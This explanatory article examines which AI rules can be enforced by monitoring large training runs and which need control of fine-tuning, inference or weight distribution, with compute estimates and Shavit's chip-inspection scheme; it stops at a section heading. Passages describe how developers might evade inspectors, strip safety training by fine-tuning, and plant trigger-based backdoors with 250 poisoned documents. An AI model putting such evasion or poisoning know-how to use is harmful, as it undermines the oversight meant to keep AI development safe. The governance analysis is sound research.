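# Which AI rules can be enforced by monitoring training, and which need control of fine-tuning, inference or distribution

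## The stages of a model's life at which a rule can apply

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. A comparatively short program combines the weights with whatever a user types to produce a reply. Computers set the weights during training by processing an enormous body of text and adjusting the weights bit by bit until the model predicts that text well. Anyone who has a copy of the finished weights can run the model or train it further.

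Governments have started to write rules for the most capable models, and researchers have outlined international agreements that would bind states to similar ones. Some of these rules cover training, such as a requirement that developers report a very large training run or get approval before starting one. Others cover what people do later, when they modify, copy or run the model. Checking this later conduct is very different from checking training, mostly because training a leading model ties up thousands of expensive chips for weeks or months, while a single server may be enough to run it.

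The difference is easiest to see by following one model from beginning to end. Suppose it has 100 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024.

### Pretraining

The first training run, and usually the largest, is pretraining. The developer assembles trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each one from those before it. The work is almost all multiplication and addition, so one can estimate the amount on the back of an envelope. To process a token, the computer multiplies by each weight once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes about 2 operations per parameter. Working out how each weight ought to change takes another pass, backwards through the model, at about double the cost. Together that is 6 operations per parameter for every token:

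training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step. (FLOP per second is something else, the speed of a chip. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled.)

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) worked out this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* for the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and it has held up well. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training, puts the factor between 5 and 8 in practice and uses 6 as its baseline. For Llama 3.1, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Many models use only some of their weights on any given token, and for those the formula should count only the active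 weights. The example model uses all of its weights on every token.

How much text should it see? A common rule for spending a training budget well, which *Don't be lazy* (2025) follows in its experiments, is 20 tokens per parameter. That means 2 trillion tokens here, and

6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Developers often go well past the 20-to-1 rule, and ten times the text would cost ten times the compute.

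To turn FLOP into machines, take the H100, a data-centre chip that has become the usual yardstick. NVIDIA, its designer, advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips over zeros, and according to a datasheet footnote from NVIDIA (2024) the speed halves without it, to about 989 trillion. Real training runs do not reach even that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation between 20 and 60 per cent. At 40 per cent, one H100 gets through about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, and pretraining the example model takes about 35,000 H100-days: 1,000 chips for five weeks. (At 20 per cent it would be 70,000 H100-days, at 60 per cent about 23,000.)

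The largest runs are much bigger than this. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1. At the same 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 29,000 H100s for a hundred days.

At this stage the actor is the developer, working in its own data centre or one rented from a cloud company. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Outsiders can detect a site that size because it needs permits and a grid connection, and its large roof shows up on satellite images. The 1,000 chips in the example would draw little more than one megawatt, which is hard to pick out in an ordinary data centre.

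It is much harder to see what the chips are computing. Shavit (2023) observes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that a model meant for public benefit and one meant for crime need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Even the size of a run is hard to judge from outside. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a lead author of the 2020 paper and a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that outsiders had generally guessed too high. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) adds that the big laboratories usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons. A cloud company knows more than the public does because it bills for the chips and the hours.

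### Post-training and release

A freshly pretrained model continues text and does little else reliably. The developer then trains it further, usually on the same sort of hardware and mainly by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

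Such enhancement may no longer take much less compute than pretraining, though Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it typically did. Erben and colleagues found in 2025 that the link between pretraining compute and ability had weakened, partly because newer methods have models generate large amounts of their own practice material. They also found that, among the makers of reasoning models, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared details of how it trained them or divided up its compute. So an outsider may know that a developer has a cluster but not how much of it goes to pretraining, reinforcement learning or serving customers. The last two are harder to tell apart because generating practice attempts is the same kind of computation as answering customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how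 they allocate compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures.

At release, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through a website or a programming interface, or it can publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. At two bytes per parameter, the example model is a 200-gigabyte file, which fits on a portable drive and can be copied without AI chips. A public release is easy to notice, but a theft or a quiet transfer may leave no sign that an outsider could find. Sastry and colleagues point out that a model can do harm before any release, when the developer uses it internally, so a rule that applies only from release may start too late.

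### Fine-tuning by others, and inference

After release, people other than the developer can act on the model. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. Its compute follows the same formula as pretraining, but it uses far less text. A company or hobbyist who fine-tunes the example model on 100 million tokens, several hundred books' worth, would use 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is about 1.8 H100-days, or a twenty-thousandth of the pretraining compute. If the customer uses a fine-tuning service that the developer runs, the developer can inspect the data and the result. If the customer downloads the weights and rents a few servers, the cloud company sees only a small, ordinary job. If the customer uses their own machines, nobody else sees the job.

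Inference is the running of the model to produce outputs. There is no backward pass, so the cost is only

inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token

or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for the example. A reply of 1,000 tokens needs about half a second of one H100's arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation. Memory is the tighter limit. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs three of them to fit at all, unless the user compresses it.

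Each reply takes little compute, but total inference compute overtakes pretraining compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For this model that is 6 trillion tokens, which a service with ten million daily users would reach in two months if each used 10,000 tokens a day. Inference on that scale happens in large data centres and is about as visible as a large training run. The company that runs the service can also keep records of what users ask. If someone runs a private copy on one server, though, Sastry and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to find out which computer is running it.

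The amount of inference also affects what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, no model succeeded when allowed fewer than 30 million tokens. For a model the size of the example, that many tokens require 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about four hours on one H100. The same weights can therefore pass or fail a test depending on an amount of compute far too small for outsiders to notice.

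### Why the chips are a point of control

Chips are the easiest input to an AI model to track. Data, algorithms and weights are information and can be copied at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects. An inspector can count them and look up their speed, their owner can cut off a user, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing AI through compute on these properties and on the small number of firms in the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds.

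Their figures for chip design are out of date. They put NVIDIA's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at more than 90 per cent, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, a rival type of chip, in the third quarter of 2026 alone, equal in computing power to 2 million NVIDIA H100s. The list of suppliers is still short, and outsiders can evidently estimate what they ship. Buyers also spend so much that it is hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that quarter.

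Chip counts have limits as evidence. The 1,000 H100s that could pretrain the example model in five weeks amount to 0.05 per cent of that one quarter's TPU shipments. By another estimate from Epoch AI, the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so someone who monitored only those developers would miss most of it.

### Setting a rule, checking it, punishing a breach

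People who talk about "controlling" AI often don't distinguish between setting a rule, verifying compliance and enforcing the rule, though these can exist separately. For example, a law might prohibit pretraining a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP unless the developer already has a plan for safety tests. Setting the rule means choosing that number and saying what the plan must contain. Verifying compliance means finding out that the example model took 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and whether its developer had a plan. If the state learns that there was no plan, it enforces the rule, perhaps with a fine or a ban on renting more chips.

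A legislature may do the first of these quickly and be unable to do the second at all. In that case penalties hardly matter, because a court can punish only a breach that somebody has discovered. Even perfect verification does not make a rule a good one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as checking that all parties follow the agreed rules, and treats whether a limit on FLOP reduces the danger that prompted it as a separate problem. The paper also urges caution about devices that both check and punish. A chip that reports its activity is a means of verification, but if someone can also switch it off remotely, whoever controls the switch has a great deal of power. The paper suggests requiring several parties to approve any use of the switch.

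Shavit's paper, which proposes a way to monitor chips for forbidden training runs, calls the party that checks compliance the Verifier and the party that must show it the Prover. Within a country, the Verifier would be a regulator and the Prover a company, though under a treaty both might be states. Baker and colleagues divide the Verifier's work into two tasks, confirming that the Prover has accurately described the computing jobs it declared and confirming that there are no undeclared ones.

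Shavit assumes a Prover that may gain by cheating but will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. This describes a large developer, or a government that values a treaty, fairly well, because both have something to lose and the Verifier knows where to find them. It describes a customer of a fine-tuning service reasonably well, since the service has an account in the customer's name. It does not describe a stranger who has downloaded the 200-gigabyte example model, has declared nothing to anyone, and has no reason to appear compliant.

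## Which rules depend only on a large training run

A regulator who monitors large computing jobs has a fair chance of catching a developer who pretrains the example model without permission, but no chance of catching someone who downloads it. Most proposed rules fall somewhere between these cases, and their wording can be misleading. For example, a ban on training models on code for breaking into computers sounds like a rule about training runs, but anyone with a model's weights and a few chips could violate it in an afternoon by fine-tuning the model.

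For monitoring of training to be enough, a rule has to meet three conditions:

- Size: nobody can break the rule without a training run large enough for the Verifier to find.
- Trace: the breach shows in the record of the run or in the model that comes out of it.
- Finality: when the run ends, the developer has either complied or not, and nothing that anyone does afterwards can change that.

This test is an interpretation of Shavit's discussion of which rules a government could enforce by monitoring training, and of the limits he sets on his scheme, but he does not state the test himself.

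A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on any training run meets all three conditions. Exceeding it takes more than 29,000 H100-days at 40 per cent utilisation, the record of the run contains the total, and no later event can alter how much compute the run used. (How small a run the Verifier can find depends on the methods of detection, so the size condition has no fixed number in it.)

The Verifier doesn't know where to look when a rule fails on size, and when a rule fails on trace, the Verifier may be unable to tell whether the developer broke it, even in the right data centre. Failures of finality are easier to overlook, because an inspector can correctly certify a developer as compliant and the developer can break the rule the next day without training anything.

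### What a training run can reveal

Shavit's scheme relies on a training transcript, a record of the data, settings and intermediate weights from which a Verifier can partly repeat the run. Given a transcript that the Verifier trusts, he lists five kinds of fact that it could establish:

- the total training compute
- properties of the training data, such as whether it includes code that exploits security flaws
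- properties of the hyperparameters, the settings that the developer chooses for the run, such as the share of training steps that use reinforcement learning
- the finished model's scores on benchmarks, including tests in which the Verifier fine-tunes the model on some task to see what it can learn
- combinations of these

As an example of a combination, he gives a rule that a model trained with more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on writing code may not score above a certain level on a certain test. He leaves the numbers blank and treats the choice of thresholds as an open research problem, because nobody at the time could reliably predict a model's abilities from the size of its training run.

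He derives three types of rule from these facts. A government could require developers to report large runs, so that it learns of new abilities early and rival developers have some assurance about each other. It could ban runs that seem too likely to produce a dangerous model, or require approval for them. Or it could require developers to add safety measures to a finished model that would otherwise pose a severe risk of accidents.

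The requirement to get approval before starting a large run meets all three conditions. But Shavit suggests that the authority could attach terms to its approval, such as better security against theft of the weights, more access for auditors, or a promise to obey later rules on how people use the model. Those terms still apply after the run ends, and a Verifier who only monitors training can't tell whether the developer keeps to them. If the authority finds out that a developer broke the terms, it can refuse that developer's next request for approval.

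Baker and colleagues build on Shavit's list and widen it. They consider any rule that one can express as measurable properties of the models, data and code in large-scale development *or deployment*, where large-scale means thousands of high-end chips working for several months. "Data" here includes what users type and what the model answers. Their table of hypothetical rules runs as follows:

- Safety and security: test leading models regularly for risks to international security; apply safety measures during development; apply others during deployment, such as filters on requests and checks on answers; halt further development or mass deployment of a model while its risks are unmanageable.
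- Transparency: disclose every leading model, its training compute or its test results.
- Sharing of benefits: give other countries access to a particular model, or to the best model one has.
- Arms control: restrict leading models specialised for military purposes.
- Norms of use: make sure that mass-deployed models respect individual rights, international agreements and the truth.

They group all of these together because the Verifier's job is largely the same for each. It has to identify which models, data and code the Prover used, and can then run whatever tests the rule requires. Rules about a company's ownership or its general cybersecurity are outside the class. But the class has to be split to show what monitoring *training* can enforce, because a halt to development is a rule about training, while a halt to mass deployment is a rule about inference. The developer can break a deployment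 halt months after the last training run has finished, using weights that inspectors have already approved.

Such a rule is still much easier to enforce than one against private use, since mass deployment is about as visible as a large training run. Baker and colleagues admit that it covers only part of the danger, because a model may not need mass deployment to do serious harm.

The stronger of the two sharing rules, which requires a country to share its best model, involves checks on both inference and training. A Verifier has to check inference to confirm that the model answering foreign users is the one the country says it is. It also has to confirm that the country isn't holding back a better model. Training records help with that as long as a better model would have needed a large run of its own.

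### Eleven rules sorted

The table below applies the test to eleven rules. A "large run" is a training run that the Verifier can find, and a "large model" is a model produced by such a run.

| Rule | Size: does a breach need a large run? | Trace: does it show in the record or the model? | Finality: does the end of the run settle it? | What enforcement needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report every run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Monitoring of training |
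| Get approval before any run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Monitoring of training |
| Keep exploit code out of at least 90% of a large run's data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Monitoring of training |
| Keep exploit code out of all of a large run's data | No | Not reliably | For that run, but later fine-tuning can add the code | Tests of the model and control of fine-tuning |
| Keep a large model below a set score on a dangerous task | Not if fine-tuning can raise the score | Yes, in the model | No | Monitoring of training, with control of fine-tuning and inference |
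| Add safety training to every large model | Yes | Yes, in the model | Settles that a safer version exists, not that anyone uses it | Monitoring of training and of deployment |
| Build no model for aiming weapons, whatever its size | No | Only if someone finds the run | Yes | Intelligence, inspection of weapons, whistleblowers |
| Do not mass-deploy a model before it passes risk tests | No | No | No | Monitoring of large-scale inference |
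| Give treaty partners access to one's best model | No | Partly | No | Monitoring of large-scale inference and of training |
| Do not fine-tune away a model's safeguards | No | No | No | Control of fine-tuning services and of weights |
| Do not copy or publish a model's weights | No | No | No | Control of distribution |

The three rules that pass concern the whole run or a large share of it. Rules about whether something small is present, or about what happens to the weights later, do badly. Several verdicts need justification, and three of them depend on how the rule is worded.

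### Ninety per cent of the data, or all of it

The example model trains on 2 trillion tokens. If a rule requires at least 90 per cent of them to be free of exploit code, a developer breaks it only by training on more than 200 billion prohibited tokens. At 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, training on 200 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 3,500 H100-days. A developer would find it hard to leave that much computing out of the record. If the record includes it, an inspector can estimate the prohibited share to within about a percentage point by checking 10,000 randomly chosen documents.

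One document is enough to break a rule that covers all of the data. For this reason, Baker and colleagues think the 90 per cent rule could be verified but do not say the same of the 100 per cent rule.

Even so small a breach may be harmful. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 planted documents altered the behaviour of every size of model they pretrained, up to 13 billion parameters, although in the largest case the documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Training the example model on 250 documents of the same average length would take about ten minutes of computation on one H100. A random sample of a million training documents would have roughly a one in five chance of including any of them.

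The inspector could have software read the whole declared dataset instead. That helps only if the declaration is complete. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may not distinguish small violations from noise, and ten missing minutes in a run of 35,000 H100-days would be a very small violation. The developer could also keep the documents out of pretraining and add them in a short fine-tuning job afterwards.

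The experiment trained the model to produce gibberish after a hidden trigger. That is much simpler to learn than how to attack a network, so 250 shouldn't be taken as the number of documents that makes a model dangerous. But the experiment does show that a model's behaviour need not depend on the share of its training data that is bad. A regulator worried about a few bad documents has to test the model for their effects, and ordinary tests can miss behaviour that appears only after a trigger.

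### Safety training that nobody has to use

A rule requiring safety training seems enforceable by monitoring training. It applies to large runs, which the Verifier can find, and the Verifier can test the finished weights to see whether the safety training had any effect.

But safety training comes late in a model's development. Before it starts, the developer already has a complete set of weights and can keep a copy. The rule can therefore lead developers to produce a safer version, but it can't make anybody use it. Shavit claims only that developers may prefer to use the safer model if all of them have to pay for safety work. He thinks they skip this work because it is expensive and their competitors might not do it.

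This is a reasonable bet when the danger is an accident that would also hurt the operator, which is the case Shavit has in mind. It is a much worse bet when the safety training removes something the operator wants, such as help with cyberattacks, because the operator then has a strong reason to go back to the earlier weights or to remove the safety training by fine-tuning. To detect this, the Verifier would have to monitor inference, checking which weights are running in the developer's data centres.

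### A military model that needs few chips

Baker and colleagues sound less sure about arms control than about any other entry in their table. They suggest limiting the use of weapons data in leading models, but add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications. Shavit likewise mentions vision models that guide terrorist drones as a serious harm his framework would not catch.

Under the formula and the 20-to-1 rule used for the example model, a model with 1 billion parameters needs 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, which takes three and a half days on a single H100. An outsider would have no reason to notice a job that small, so monitoring large training runs can't enforce a ban that covers military models of every size.

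Limiting the ban to leading models only partly fixes it. A state could pretrain a large general-purpose model with no weapons data, pass every inspection, and then fine-tune it on weapons data with a few H100-days of compute. Inspectors would catch a state that needed weapons data on the scale of pretraining, but a state seems more likely to want a general model with a little specialist training.

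### The argument for regulating upstream

If so few rules pass the test, why do so many proposals concentrate on training? Shavit sketches the reasoning in his section on limitations. The newest full statement is by Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of the most advanced AI. The argument has three explicit premises:

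1. A large training run is visible, because it takes so many specialised chips.
2. Once a model exists, people can copy its weights unseen.
3. To police what people do with a copy on a small scale, a government would have to watch personal computers.

So the government should act before or during training, while there is still activity it can observe. The argument also assumes that a model's danger depends mostly on how it was trained. Critics have raised serious objections to all four claims.

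#### Large training runs are visible

Barnett writes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at MIRI, rely on the same difference between training and use in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that would prohibit training above a compute threshold.

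The main objection is that the training run needed for any given ability keeps getting smaller. Barnett collects estimates that better algorithms cut the necessary compute by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. At a factor of 3, the 35,000 H100-days for the example model would shrink in five years to about 144, which is four H100s working for five weeks. At a factor of 60, they would shrink to about ten in two years. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over many sites, each of which might be too small to attract an inspector. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that as the necessary compute falls, the search for hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail.

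Barnett accepts most of this and says a training threshold works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. There are two ways to respond when those conditions weaken, and Baker and colleagues take the modest one. They think withholding a given ability from everyone forever is probably not viable, and they see monitoring as a way to understand the newest abilities and build defences before those abilities spread.

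Scher and colleagues would instead restrict research on better algorithms. They expect to verify this through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, which they consider feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also look for unapproved methods in the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows. But a researcher can think of a better algorithm without any large run, so monitoring training can't enforce the research ban, even though the strictest version of the upstream approach depends on it.

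A more immediate problem is that the building is currently more visible than the computation inside it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern AI through chips, classes two of the tools most needed for treaty verification as still in research and development. One is an on-chip meter that counts FLOP, and the other is a method of proving what a training run consisted of.

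#### Copies leave no sign

Barnett puts the largest open-weight models at around a terabyte, small enough to copy easily, and concludes that a state could delete every copy of a dangerous model and be unable to prove it. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves intermediate versions. The developer could also take out another copy more easily than any thief could. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If that is right, the parties to a treaty can't count on undoing a breach after they discover it.

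Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that copied weights may not be worth much. If the best performance comes from letting a model work on each problem for a very long time, whoever steals or downloads the weights still has to pay for that inference, which in Ord's scenario could cost far more than training the model. The weights, and keeping them secret, would then matter less strategically.

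This is a good reason to doubt that a thief could match a large company's whole business, but a weaker reason to worry less about a single attack. One H100 running a model the size of the example needs only about four hours to get through 30 million tokens, the minimum in AISI's simulated network attack. Ord's scenario also assumes that pretraining has stalled at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, or is advancing only slowly. If training keeps improving what a model can do at a given running cost, a stolen file keeps most of its value.

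Another response is to make copies of a model useless without particular chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists such models among its measures and rates their technical readiness as low.

#### Policing small-scale use means watching personal computers

Shavit objects to hardware rules on small-scale use because enforcing them thoroughly would mean surveillance of citizens' own machines, which he calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Scher and colleagues agree that such surveillance would be wrong, and also doubt that it would work.

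Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card priced under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real gap may be somewhat longer, since developers of small models tend to tune them for benchmarks. Even so, a government that wanted to stop people from running last year's best model would have had to inspect gaming computers.

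Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, offers a way around the dilemma. Companies that run models for customers operate between the training cluster and the home computer, and they already identify accounts, count usage, filter answers and cut off users. Ansari compares them to banks. Governments require banks to know their customers and report suspicious payments, so they don't need to watch every wallet. Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms for governing inference that Ansari reviews already have a technical basis in commercial use.

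That weakens the premise considerably for models whose developers keep the weights, but barely affects it for downloaded or stolen weights. Ansari's ratings assume a cooperative company and a user of modest skill, and Ansari acknowledges that none of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a capable state that runs models on its own machines. Shavit's premise should therefore apply only once others have the weights, when policing small-scale use means watching personal computers.

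#### A model's danger depends on its training

Shavit acknowledges that his framework is useful only while large-scale training remains necessary for the most advanced models. If it isn't necessary, a Verifier could have a perfect record of every large run in the world and still miss dangerous systems. Ansari argues that training is already only part of the picture, because developers now get more out of a model at deployment by letting it reason for longer or connecting it to tools and memory.

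Ord gives a rule of thumb for the size of the effect. Multiplying the inference compute by ten is worth about as much as multiplying the pretraining compute by 10^0.7, or 5. In powers of ten:

effective compute = pretraining compute + 0.7 × increase in inference compute

Thus a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP on training would still allow it.

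The formula is rough. The studies behind it put the exponent anywhere from 0.5 to 1, and Ord says that many techniques stop improving well before such large multiples, though OpenAI had already shown one of its models making use of a 10,000-fold increase. The gains are also largest on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Still, a better number wouldn't solve the problem, because existing rules, Ord writes, aim "to regulate dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". Training compute is a property of the model, but a threshold that also counted inference would depend on what each user does with it.

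Barnett's partial answer is that if dangerous performance takes a great deal of inference, it may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch. This holds for anyone who wants such performance all day, but not for someone with one hard problem. An ordinary reply from the example model takes half a second on one H100, so a reply using 10,000 times as much inference would take under an hour and a half on the same chip.

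#### When the dangerous model already exists

Even if all its premises hold, the upstream argument applies only to models that nobody has trained yet. Scher and colleagues concede this about their own treaty. They write that if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, governments must control inference as well as training, and that the controls on inference would be more invasive. Barnett writes that this would involve supervising even small clusters, and either detecting forbidden uses or confirming that the chips run only approved models. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis treat restricting training, post-training and inference as three separate capacities that a government might need, and observe that restricting training becomes less relevant once dangerous models exist.

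How long the argument holds therefore depends on the danger in question. Barnett, writing in August 2026 about catastrophes on the scale of human extinction, says that existing systems are not dangerous in that sense and that a treaty could leave people free to run them. For lesser harms, the argument may already have failed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the best downloadable model was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. If those closed models could already do serious damage in the spring of 2026, people could download roughly equivalent models by October, and a limit on future training runs would not prevent their use.

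## How a regulator could check a large training run

A computation leaves nothing behind for an inspector to examine. A month after a forbidden training run, the same chips may be serving customers, and their owner can claim they were always used that way. Laws with training-compute thresholds currently depend on developers to report their own totals because, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026), no technical building block for verifying training exists.

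Shavit published a design for checking large training runs in 2023, and most later work fills in or replaces parts of it. In this design, chips record traces of what they compute, their owner keeps records that explain the traces, and inspectors examine a random sample of the chips. A computer that both sides trust repeats parts of the run, and a registry lists who owns every chip. The system has to work even if the owner lies, while letting an honest owner keep its data and weights private.

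### Snapshots and transcripts

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so the developer splits the weights into pieces called shards and puts them on different chips. Each training step updates the shards. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (built-in software that runs beneath the owner's programs) interrupts the work at random moments, on average once every ten days. It copies the chip's current shard to storage that the owner controls and computes a hash, which is a short code calculated from the copied file. Anyone with the file can recalculate the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash or, in practice, find a different file with the same hash.

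The chip either stores the hash in memory that only its firmware can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server the Verifier trusts. The timing of snapshots has to be random because an owner who knew when the next one was due could swap in weights that wouldn't reveal a violation just beforehand.

The hash reveals nothing about the model, but if the Verifier later asks for the shard, only the original will match the hash. A shard of millions or billions of numbers is very unlikely to come from training with different data, a different data order or different settings. The owner's training transcript therefore has to include the random seed and the exact order of the data, as well as checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals.

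For each snapshot, the owner gives the Verifier the hashes of the matching transcript. The owner does this for small runs too, because a single shard doesn't show how large its run was.

The firmware still needs a way to find the weights, because different programs keep them in different regions of memory. AI chips also run other heavy jobs, such as climate models, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way to tell these from training. Until someone finds one, some chips must be exempt from logging, and the guarantee covers only the chips that the owner allows the Verifier to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates logging weights on chips as moderately feasible and one to five years away.

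### How many chips to inspect

Remote reports from the chips would be enough to deter most owners. But a government's hackers have unlimited time alone with the hardware, and Shavit accepts that they could defeat its security features. They would usually have to damage the chip to do so, so he adds physical inspections, held in the data centre or at a neutral site to which the owner sends the servers. An inspector confirms the serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. If an owner refuses, the Verifier has a reason to suspect guilt, as in a financial audit.

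One chip with a snapshot from the forbidden run, or with signs of tampering, is enough to expose the owner. The number of chips to inspect is

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ ÷ T)

where

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period
- p is the desired probability of catching the run
- H is the threshold, in FLOP
- a is the number of FLOP that one chip can perform in a day
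- T is the length of the run, in days
- C is the number of chips that the owner has
- f is the average number of snapshots that a chip saves per day
- Tₘ is the length of the monitoring period in days, which is also how soon after the run's end the Verifier wants to catch it.

The smallest number of chips that can perform H operations in T days is H ÷ aT, and dividing this by C gives the probability that a randomly chosen chip was one of them. The term 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ) is the probability that such a chip saved at least one snapshot during the period. The product of these two probabilities is the chance that a single inspection finds evidence. The logarithms give the number of inspections needed to reduce the chance that all of them miss to 1 − p. The last factor spreads the inspections over several periods if the run is long.

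Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and a training run takes 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Shavit's projection for a model with 280 billion parameters. He assumes each chip performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ per day. The run and the monitoring period both last 30 days, f is 0.1, and the Verifier wants a 90 per cent chance of success.

- The run needs about 114,600 chip-days, which is 3,820 chips for 30 days, or 3.82 per cent of the company's stock.
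- The chance that one of those chips saved a snapshot is 1 − e⁻³, or 95 per cent.
- A single inspection therefore finds evidence with probability 0.0382 × 0.95 = 0.0363.
- The number of inspections is log(0.1) ÷ log(0.9637), or about 62.

Sixty-two chips a month is about 760 a year, close to the 771 in Shavit's table. He assumes that the company uses every chip at full speed. This is the hardest case for the inspectors because the run uses the fewest chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, the same run would occupy 9,550 chips, and 24 inspections a month would be enough.

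Catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, takes far more inspections. GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which 121 H100s at full speed could complete in a month. To find one of those chips among 100,000, the Verifier has to make about 2,000 inspections a month, or 24,300 a year, equivalent to almost a quarter of the company's chips. A run 32 times smaller takes about 32 times as many inspections. Inspections could in principle still catch small runs, but at some point inspectors would have to be on site almost constantly.

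Inspectors may also miss a run that only slightly exceeds the threshold H. A snapshot from before the run reached H doesn't show a violation, because the owner could have stopped there. Only later snapshots can show one, and a run that ends soon after passing H may leave none. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the example model with its 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP breaks the rule, but the inspectors can't count on catching it. Shavit proposes halving H in the formula, so that inspectors start asking questions at 5 × 10²³ FLOP. For an owner of 100,000 chips, that takes about 1,250 inspections a month instead of 630. He also doubts that missing runs between H and 2H matters much, since models improve slowly with extra compute.

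### Ways around the inspectors

A company might try to avoid detection by training on fewer chips for longer. Shavit calculates that even stretching a run to a hundred times its original length reduces the probability of detection by less than 5 per cent, because each chip is less likely to be in any one sample but faces more rounds of sampling. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely.

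Splitting the run among several companies hides it better, since each one contributes only a small share of its chips. A government could order its companies to do this. Inspectors can counter it by treating the whole world's chips as if they had one owner, but this requires far more inspections. Assuming 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit calculates that catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that takes about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 in 2021.

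There are more chips now, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. With that number, Shavit's formula gives about 160 inspectors if the average chip is as fast as an H100 and 470 if it is three times as fast. Faster chips require more inspectors because each run needs fewer chips. An agency of either size would still be small by international standards. Catching runs the size of GPT-3 on H100s would require about 4,900 inspectors.

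### Repeating part of the run

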